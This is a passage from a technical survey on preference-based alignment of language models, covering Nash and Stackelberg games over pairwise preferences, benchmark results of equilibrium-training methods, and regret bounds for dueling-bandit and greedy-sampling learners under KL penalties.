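For the Bradley-Terry model, where the policy maximises a score between 0 and 1, the constant is about 120 when η is 1. The two gaps are in different units, but most of the difference between the constants comes from the proofs. In the general case, a change in one player's policy changes the other's best response, and the bound grows by an exponential factor each time the proof converts an error under one policy into an error under another. When the paper's η is 2, which is 1 on the scale used here, the constant for general preferences rises to 2.3 billion.

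These constants come from upper bounds on how much data is needed. They don't show that learning a general preference function takes 800 times as much data as learning scores, since a better proof could reduce either number. The same caution applies to comparisons between papers. On the payoff scale at η = 1/2, the constant of Wu and colleagues is about 191,000 and that of Zhang and colleagues is about 96, but they multiply different measures of coverage. Suppose judges compare pairs drawn from a reference policy that gives a hundred answers equal probability, and the class allows any payoff for each pair. The coverage is then 1 for Wu and colleagues and about 5,000 for Zhang and colleagues, so the bound of Wu and colleagues is smaller. If a more restricted class lowers the coverage for Zhang and colleagues to 5, their bound is smaller by a factor of about 400.

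For learners that can collect new comparisons, *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) removes the exponential factor without training a separate preference model.

### Language models trained towards equilibrium

Instead of computing the exact equilibrium, practical methods use policy-gradient training, which samples answers and makes the winning ones more likely. Munos and colleagues trained summarisation models this way, using a learned preference model to compare answers. Their method, Nash-MD, compares each new answer with one from an opponent that blends the current policy with the initial one. They then used a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the finished policies with one another.

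| Weight of the initial policy in the opponent | Win rate against a policy trained on scores |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (only the initial policy) | 14.8% |

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, quotes the 59.8%, the best of these results. The others range from slightly better to much worse than training on scores. Playing only against the initial policy works badly, probably because that opponent is too easy to beat. Munos and colleagues say they were not trying to show that either approach is superior, since the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

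*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested another method, Direct Nash Optimization. Over three rounds, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. These gains are large, but each comes from a single run, and GPT-4o both judged the results and supplied the ratings and model answers used in training. When open models from the same families supplied the ratings and model answers instead, 62% and 82% of the gains remained, respectively.

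The experiment provides little evidence about the value of an equilibrium. In the practical version of the method, the AI annotator rates each answer separately, and the learner trains with the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings are far apart. Because each answer gets a single score, the labels for a prompt can never form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantees do not cover this procedure. Removing GPT-4o's own answers from the candidates lowered the final win rate considerably, which suggests that much of the gain came from imitating a stronger model.

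They also cite AlpacaEval 2.0 results for two methods. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization, which uses a pairwise preference model, reached 42.6% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. SimPO, which assumes scores, reached 44.7% with a model of the same size. The two methods started from different versions of Llama 3, so these results don't show which target is better, but they also provide no evidence of a large advantage for the equilibrium.

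A developer can also use a payoff function without training the policy. Hosseini and colleagues sample several answers from an existing model, estimate the payoff of every pair, and compute the equilibrium among the samples by linear programming. The system then draws its answer from that equilibrium. This method and a faster self-play version clearly improved on the base model on three datasets and matched a fine-tuned model's win rate on a summarisation task. The procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it works for models whose weights are not public. However, it has to be repeated for each prompt.

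### Is a random answer acceptable?

When no answer beats all the others, an equilibrium policy has to randomise. Pásztor and colleagues argue that this is undesirable where users need consistent answers. Two people who ask the same medical question could get different advice merely because the judges' preferences form a cycle. Language models usually sample their answers anyway, and a KL penalty keeps any policy random, including one trained on scores. But the equilibrium policy stays random even if the developer removes the penalty.

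Their alternative is a Stackelberg game, in which a Leader gives an answer and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. Without a penalty, the Leader has no reason to randomise, because the Follower responds to the answer itself. The Leader therefore picks the answer with the highest worst-case payoff. In the population split 45/30/25, A's worst payoff is -0.1, B's is -0.4 and C's is -0.5, so the Leader always gives A.

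The drawback of consistency is that judges prefer C to the Leader's answer 55% of the time, whereas no answer beats the Nash mix on average. The Leader's choice can also change abruptly. With groups of 34%, 33% and 33%, the Leader gives A, but moving one percentage point from the first group to the second makes it give B, just as with a score fit.

Pásztor and colleagues see the Follower as the main benefit, because users can ask for another answer. Suppose the three groups are equally large and a user's favourite is A. Two independent draws from the Nash mix include A with probability 56%, and three draws include it with probability 70%. A Follower that always gives the answer that beats the previous one goes around the cycle, so A appears with probability 67% within two answers and 100% within three. But a system that drew from the Nash mix without repeating an answer would do equally well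 in this example.

In their experiments, they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on prompts from HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings, and had a preference model based on those ratings judge the results:

| | Win rate against the score-trained policy | Win rate against the Nash-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-trained policy | 60.7% | |
| Leader | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Follower | 65.6% | 59.4% |

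The Leader and the Nash policy perform practically the same. The Follower does better, but it improves on a first draft, so each of its answers takes two generations. Asking the Nash policy to revise its own answers did not help, as judges preferred the revision only 49% of the time. Training a model specifically to revise therefore seems to matter more than which equilibrium the first answer comes from.

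They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The starting model had a length-corrected win rate of 8.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0. After training, the Leader reached 35.0% and the Follower 44.6%, compared with 33.4% for a version that other researchers had trained with DPO. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the Follower scored 61.9%, below both the starting model (67.5%) and the DPO version (75.2%). They did not report a Nash-trained model at this size.

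### Averages can hide bad failures

Both games use average payoffs, which ignore how wins and losses are distributed. Suppose one answer breaks even against every answer the opponent might give, while another always beats half of them and always loses to the other half. Both have an average payoff of 0. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer should prefer the first answer when some losses may be harmful.

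They replace the average over the opponent's answers with a risk measure, a formula from finance that gives bad outcomes extra weight. If the extra weight is moderate, the game still has a unique equilibrium that self-play can reach, and the error from limited data still shrinks like 1/n. In their experiments, the risk-adjusted policies won more comparisons on safety, with no statistically significant loss in overall win rate.

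A learner needs payoffs for individual pairs of answers to make this adjustment, because an answer's average win rate does not show which answers it loses to.

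## Choosing which comparisons to collect while learning

The bounds in the previous section depend on how well a fixed dataset covers the answers that matter at equilibrium. This coverage can be very poor for language models. Ye and colleagues considered using answers from one Gemma model to train a smaller one, and measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the two models. At that divergence, typical answers from one model are practically impossible under the other.

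A learner who can ask judges for new labels can fill such gaps. It repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the payoff function from all the labels so far.
2. Receive a prompt and choose two answers to it.
3. Ask a judge which answer is better.
4. Add the label to the data and fit again.

Dudík and colleagues posed this problem in 2015 in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. The most informative comparisons may involve poor answers. If the judges are also the system's users, as in a search engine, collecting those comparisons gives them worse results.

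### Regret when no answer is best

Regret is the total loss over T rounds from choosing answers worse than a benchmark. If one answer beats all the others, it is the natural benchmark, and the loss in a round is the benchmark's average payoff against the two answers shown.

With cyclic preferences, no fixed benchmark works. In the rock-paper-scissors table, each winning answer has a payoff of 0.6. Suppose a learner always shows C. Its regret measured against A is negative because C beats A, but an opponent who gives B wins 80% of the time. The equilibrium mix also fails as a benchmark because it breaks even against every answer, so every learner would have zero regret.

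Dudík and colleagues measure regret against an opponent who plays the one policy that does best over all the rounds together. A learner that shows A, B and C in rotation has no regret by this measure, because any fixed answer wins, ties and loses equally often against it, even though an opponent who knew the rotation could win every round.

In *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, Saha and Krishnamurthy let the opponent respond anew in each round. The opponent knows the learner's probabilities for that round, and the regret is

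the largest value, over all answers c, of the average of (g(x,c,a) + g(x,c,b))/2

where the average is over the learner's random choice of a and b. The rotating learner now has a regret of 0.6 per round, and a learner who draws uniformly has none. The opponent must not see which answers the learner actually drew. If it did, it could get 0.3 against any two different answers and 0.6 against the same answer twice, so no learner could keep its average regret below 0.3.

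A useful learner has regret that grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss per round approaches zero.

### Turning regression into a choice of pairs

Because the learner chooses each pair based on earlier labels, Saha and Krishnamurthy use online regression, which predicts each pair's payoff before receiving its label. For any sequence of pairs and labels, the total squared loss exceeds that of the best function in the class G by at most a known amount, R. If G is finite, R can be as small as 2 log|G|, regardless of the number of rounds. If G contains the true payoff function, the squared errors of the predictions on the chosen pairs also add up to at most about R.

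For each new prompt, the routine predicts the payoffs among K candidate answers. The learner then looks for probabilities p that satisfy, for every answer i,

(estimated average payoff of i against p) + 2/(γ × p(i)) ≤ 5K/γ

and draws both answers independently from p. The number γ controls how much the learner trusts its estimates. Since the second term is positive, no answer can beat the mix by more than 5K/γ according to the estimates, so a large γ brings p close to the estimated equilibrium. The second term also keeps every probability above zero. An answer that loses to the mix by an average of m gets a probability of at least 2/(5K + γm). With three answers and γ = 100, an answer that breaks even gets at least 13%, and one that loses by 0.5 gets at least 3%.

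Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that suitable probabilities exist whenever γ is at least 2K. Their proof uses the minimax theorem to let the learner choose after the opponent. The learner can then nearly copy the opponent's mix, and by skew-symmetry any mix has zero expected payoff against itself.

The rule also controls the true payoffs. Let e be the amount by which the true payoff of i against b exceeds the estimate. For any e,

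e ≤ (γ × p(i)/4) × e² + 1/(γ × p(i))

because the two terms on the right multiply to e²/4, and the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The last term is smaller than the allowance of 2/(γ × p(i)) in the rule. When we average over b, the first term is at most γ/4 times the expected squared error on the pair the learner draws, since the learner itself draws i with probability p(i). The regret in a round is therefore at most

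5K/γ + (γ/4) × (expected squared error on the drawn pair)

Over T rounds the squared errors add up to at most R, and the best choice of γ gives a total regret of √(5KTR). For a finite class this is of order √(K × T × log|G|), the best possible rate. With ten answers and a million functions, the average regret per round is at most 0.37 after 10,000 rounds and 0.037 after a million.

For a single prompt and an unrestricted payoff table, log|G| grows like K², so the regret bound is of order √(K³T), which is worse than the √(KT) that other methods reach. The algorithm also needs a list of candidates short enough to compare in full, so it cannot treat every possible text as an answer.

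### Why the method needs realizability

The guarantee for online regression compares the routine with the best function in the class. If the class does not contain the true payoff function, the routine can match the best function's loss and still be far from the true payoffs, and the bound on the squared errors fails.

Dudík and colleagues did not assume realizability. One of their methods has two copies of a bandit algorithm compete against each other and achieves the √T rate, but it must track every policy in the class. Their faster method has higher regret, of order T^(2/3).

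Saha and Krishnamurthy explain why it is hard to get both speed and the better rate. Suppose A always beats B, A and C are even, and B beats C by a small payoff ε. C's only weakness is its loss to B, so the learner can measure it only by comparing B with C. Each such comparison costs a regret of at least 0.5, because A would beat B and tie with C. The standard fast methods for ordinary bandits, where the learner observes rewards, estimate the regret of every policy to within about 1/√T. Doing so here takes a number of comparisons proportional to T, so the total regret is also proportional to T. This rules out one style of proof, though a fast method of another kind may exist. (In this example, a learner could simply settle on A without ever measuring C's weakness.)

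### How often new comparisons can surprise the learner

Other researchers study algorithms that choose pairs whose payoff is still uncertain given the data. To bound the regret, they use the eluder dimension, which limits how often such pairs can arise.

Chen and colleagues call a new pair independent of the earlier ones, at scale α, if two functions in the class nearly agree on the earlier pairs, with squared differences that add up to at most α², but differ by at least α on the new one. Their eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is independent of those before it, at some common scale no smaller than α.

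With three answers and no noise, the learner can be surprised three times if each payoff can have any value, because knowing the payoffs for A against B and B against C gives no information about A against C. If the payoffs are differences between scores, the first two determine the third, so the learner can be surprised only twice. With a hundred answers, the maximum number of surprises is 4,950 in the first case and 99 in the second. When the payoff is a weighted sum of features, the dimension is at most on the order of the number of features times a logarithmic factor.

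The bound can be much larger for curved models. If the payoff comes from a logistic curve, the bound grows with the square of the ratio between the curve's steepest and flattest slopes. For score gaps of up to 6, that ratio is about 100, which makes the bound about 10,000 times larger.

A class can be small and still have a large eluder dimension. Suppose a hundred answers are either all even with one another or all even except for one pair, whose payoff is 0.6. There are 4,951 possible payoff tables, so log|G| is only 8.5. But a learner who finds that one pair is even still knows almost nothing about the next pair, so the eluder dimension is 4,950.

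### Optimistic methods

Optimism means treating an option as good until the data show otherwise. Chen and colleagues fit the preference function by least squares and keep every function in the class that is close to the fit on the past comparisons. The uncertainty of a pair is the largest disagreement between any two remaining functions on that pair. They then keep each policy that might be unbeaten because its estimated chance of winning plus the uncertainty is at least 1/2 against every other policy. Finally, they choose the two remaining policies whose comparison is most uncertain.

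The regret in each round is at most of the order of this uncertainty, and the eluder dimension d limits how often the uncertainty can be large. If the learner only has to learn preferences, the total regret is of order √(d × T × log|G|), ignoring other logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can do much better when preferences are linear in known features. They acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient.

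They measure regret against a policy that beats or ties every other. If policies may randomise, the equilibrium mix is such a policy. But in rock-paper-scissors every learner has zero regret against it, so the guarantee is not very informative about cyclic preferences.

Ye and colleagues' online algorithm for preference games draws the two answers in each comparison from different policies. The first policy is the regularised equilibrium of the current estimate, and the second, which they call the enhancer, is chosen to make the comparison as uncertain as possible. The squared uncertainties, each capped at 1, add up to at most d over all the batches of comparisons, so after 2d batches at least one must have had a squared uncertainty of 1/2 or less. If the batches are large enough, the first policy in that batch is close to equilibrium. The number of comparisons grows like d²/ε², where ε is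 the allowed gap.

Nobody knows how to compute this uncertainty exactly for a large neural network, so Ye and colleagues approximate the enhancer by sampling four answers from the current policy, holding a tournament among them and using the winner. They tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters over three rounds. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for IPO trained on a fixed set of comparisons and 4.6% for the starting model.

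The improvement shows that collecting new labels helps, but exploration may contribute little to it. The winner of a tournament is an answer the judge likes, and its payoff may not be uncertain. The experiment also has no control in which the learner collects the same number of new labels without a tournament.

### Why a KL penalty makes plain sampling enough

In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that a learner with a KL penalty does not need an enhancer. In each round, their algorithm refits the model and computes the regularised equilibrium, as in their offline method. It then draws one answer from the equilibrium policy and the other from the reference policy. This is called greedy sampling because the learner always acts on its current best estimate.

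Greedy learners normally fail because they can stop trying an option after a few unlucky results. The KL penalty prevents this by keeping every answer at the regularised equilibrium at least exp(-2η) times as likely as under the reference policy. This lower limit matches the upper limit of exp(2η) from the previous section. If η is 1 and the reference policy gives an answer 10% of the time, the learner gives it at least 1.35% of the time, however badly the answer has done so far.

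The penalty also reduces the regret caused by errors in the estimated payoffs. As in the previous section, the gap to the regularised equilibrium is proportional to the square of the payoff error. After t rounds the error is of order 1/√t, so its square is of order 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds, 1/√t adds up to about 199 and 1/t to only 9.8. The regret over T rounds therefore grows like log T instead of √T.

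This regret differs from Saha and Krishnamurthy's. It compares the learner with the regularised equilibrium and counts only the policy that supplies the first answer. The second answer always comes from the reference policy, which never improves. Leaving it out is reasonable when paid judges label the answers and users see only the finished policy's answers. But a search engine that shows both answers to its users would give them a reference-policy answer in every round, and this regret would not count any resulting loss in quality.

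Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations with six possible answers and a linear preference model. Greedy sampling and optimism had similar regret, though greedy sampling's was slightly higher in later rounds. For general preferences, the optimistic method was a tournament like that of Ye and colleagues, because the original enhancer was too hard to compute. For Bradley-Terry preferences, they used an actual uncertainty bonus and found the same pattern.

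### Removing the eluder dimension

The bound of Wu and colleagues still contains the eluder dimension, so for the class of 4,951 tables it would be hundreds of times larger than with log|G| alone. In September 2026, Wang, Hong and Wang removed this factor in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* without changing the algorithm.

Their proof uses the limits on the policy a second time. Every policy the learner might use stays within a fixed factor of the reference policy, and therefore of every other policy the learner might use. The pairs from earlier rounds are then representative of the pairs it will draw next, up to that factor. The average squared error over the first t rounds is of order log(|G|T/δ)/t, so the error under the current policy is at most a constant times as large. Adding this up over the rounds gives a regret of order

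η × exp(6η) × log T × log(|G|T/δ)

on the payoff scale. For Bradley-Terry scores between 0 and 1, the exponential is exp(2η).

Wang, Hong and Wang also analyse an optimistic method, whose regret is of order η × d or √(d × T), whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, the greedy bound is better when exp(6η) × log T is less than d. For 10,000 rounds, this requires an eluder dimension d above 185 when η is 1/2, and above about 3,700 when η is 1. An unrestricted table for a hundred answers has 4,950 pairs, so it passes both thresholds. When η is 2, the dimension would have to exceed 1.5 million, which is impossible because the dimension used in this bound cannot exceed the number of rounds.

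They illustrate the tradeoff with a 5,000-round simulation of three contexts, three answers and five candidate functions. Greedy sampling had much lower regret for small and moderate η, while optimism did better when η was very large. The learner observed a noisy reward for a single answer in each round, so the simulation did not test learning from comparisons. The result also differs from that of Wu and colleagues, who found that optimism was slightly better at a moderate penalty. The size of the uncertainty bonus may explain the difference, since a bonus large enough for a proof can cause far more exploration than a small problem needs.

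### Other penalties and bilinear preferences

Some penalties, such as one based on Tsallis entropy, let the policy move further from the reference and set some probabilities to exactly zero. Lee and colleagues asked whether regret can still grow slowly under these penalties. They assume the bilinear model described earlier, with its unknown skew-symmetric matrix.

They prove that the gap is still proportional to the squared error for any strongly convex penalty, which is one that curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic. Let X be the most an opponent could gain against the learned policy, D the distance from that policy to the opponent's best response, and E the size of the estimation error. Skew-symmetry makes the main error term vanish when the opponent copies the learner, so this term can be at most of order E × D. Strong convexity makes D² at most of order η × X, because a distant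 best response must gain a lot to be worth its penalty. Together these give

X ≤ constant × (E × √(η × X) + E²)

and solving for X shows that it is at most of order (η + 1) × E². The proof never uses the softmax formula.

Since the penalty no longer guarantees exploration, the data must get their variety from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues assume an exploration policy whose answers vary in every direction of the feature space. The constant C_min is the smallest average squared feature value in any direction. The learner draws one answer from its estimated equilibrium and the other from the exploration policy. With m features and the logistic curve, the regret is at most of order

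η × m⁴ × (log T)² / C_min or m² × √(T/C_min) × log T

whichever is smaller. Neither bound is exponential in η, and the second remains valid as the penalty disappears. But the first is very large in absolute terms. Because feature vectors have length at most 1, C_min cannot exceed 1/m, so ten features give a factor of at least 100,000 before the logarithms.

For shorter runs with many features, they suggest using the exploration policy for a set number of rounds, estimating a low-rank matrix, and then committing to its equilibrium policy. If the matrix has rank 2r, the regret is of order √(η × r × T)/C_min², up to logarithmic factors. This grows faster with T, but for well-spread features it contains a factor of about m² instead of m⁵.

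The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants and most logarithms:

| Method | Main assumptions | What the regret measures | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression and a computed mix (Saha and Krishnamurthy) | True payoff in the class, K candidate answers | Both answers, against the best response in each round | √(K × T × log\|G\|) |
| Optimism (Chen and colleagues) | True function in the class, some policy unbeaten | Both answers, against that policy | √(d × T × log\|G\|) |
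| Greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues) | True function in the class, KL penalty | First policy only, with the penalty | d × log(\|G\|T), times a factor exponential in η |
| Greedy sampling (Wang, Hong and Wang) | Same | Same | η × exp(6η) × log T × log(\|G\|T) |
| Optimism (Wang, Hong and Wang) | Same | Same | Smaller of η × d and √(d × T) |
| Greedy sampling (Lee and colleagues) | Bilinear preferences, strongly convex penalty, varied features | Same | Smaller of η × m⁴ × (log T)²/C_min and m² × √(T/C_min) |

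### What a developer can take from these results

Plain sampling is a sensible default when the penalty is strong (η around 1 or less on the payoff scale) and paid judges provide the labels. The developer draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and doesn't need to estimate uncertainty.

Greedy sampling will not discover excellent answers that the reference policy almost never gives. Suppose the reference policy gives the best answer once in a million samples. With η at 1, the regularised equilibrium gives it at most 7.4 times in a million, so a learner that never finds it has almost no regret. A developer who wants the policy to give such answers often needs a weaker penalty or a better reference policy. A weaker penalty also strengthens the case for deliberate exploration.

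Exploration is also more useful when labels are expensive and there are few enough candidates to measure uncertainty properly, as with a short list of search rankings. Asking for several comparisons at once can also help. Chen and colleagues show that if the learner presents n answers together and gets a label for every pair, the part of their bound due to unknown preferences falls by a factor of √n for the same total number of answers.

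All the bounds in the table assume that the function class contains the true function. This assumption fails if preferences are cyclic and the learner fits scores, and the scores then depend on which pairs the judges compare. In an online loop, earlier scores influence which pairs are compared next, so an early error can affect the data that should correct it, and running more rounds does not remove the problem.

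Most of the results also assume that preferences stay the same. Suppose a pair has a payoff of 0.6 for its first 10,000 labels and -0.6 after that. A learner that weights all labels equally needs another 10,000 before its estimate for the pair reaches zero. Saha and Krishnamurthy note that their method can handle slowly drifting preferences if the regression routine can track them. The analyses of greedy sampling do not cover drifting preferences.

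The theory does not cover language models at full scale, partly because its algorithms refit the payoff function after every label or large batch and then compute an exact equilibrium, while developers run a few rounds of approximate training. The penalties in use may also be too weak for the greedy bounds to be informative. At η = 12.5, the lowest value compatible with the training run that Ye and colleagues cite, the factor exp(6η) is about 10³².
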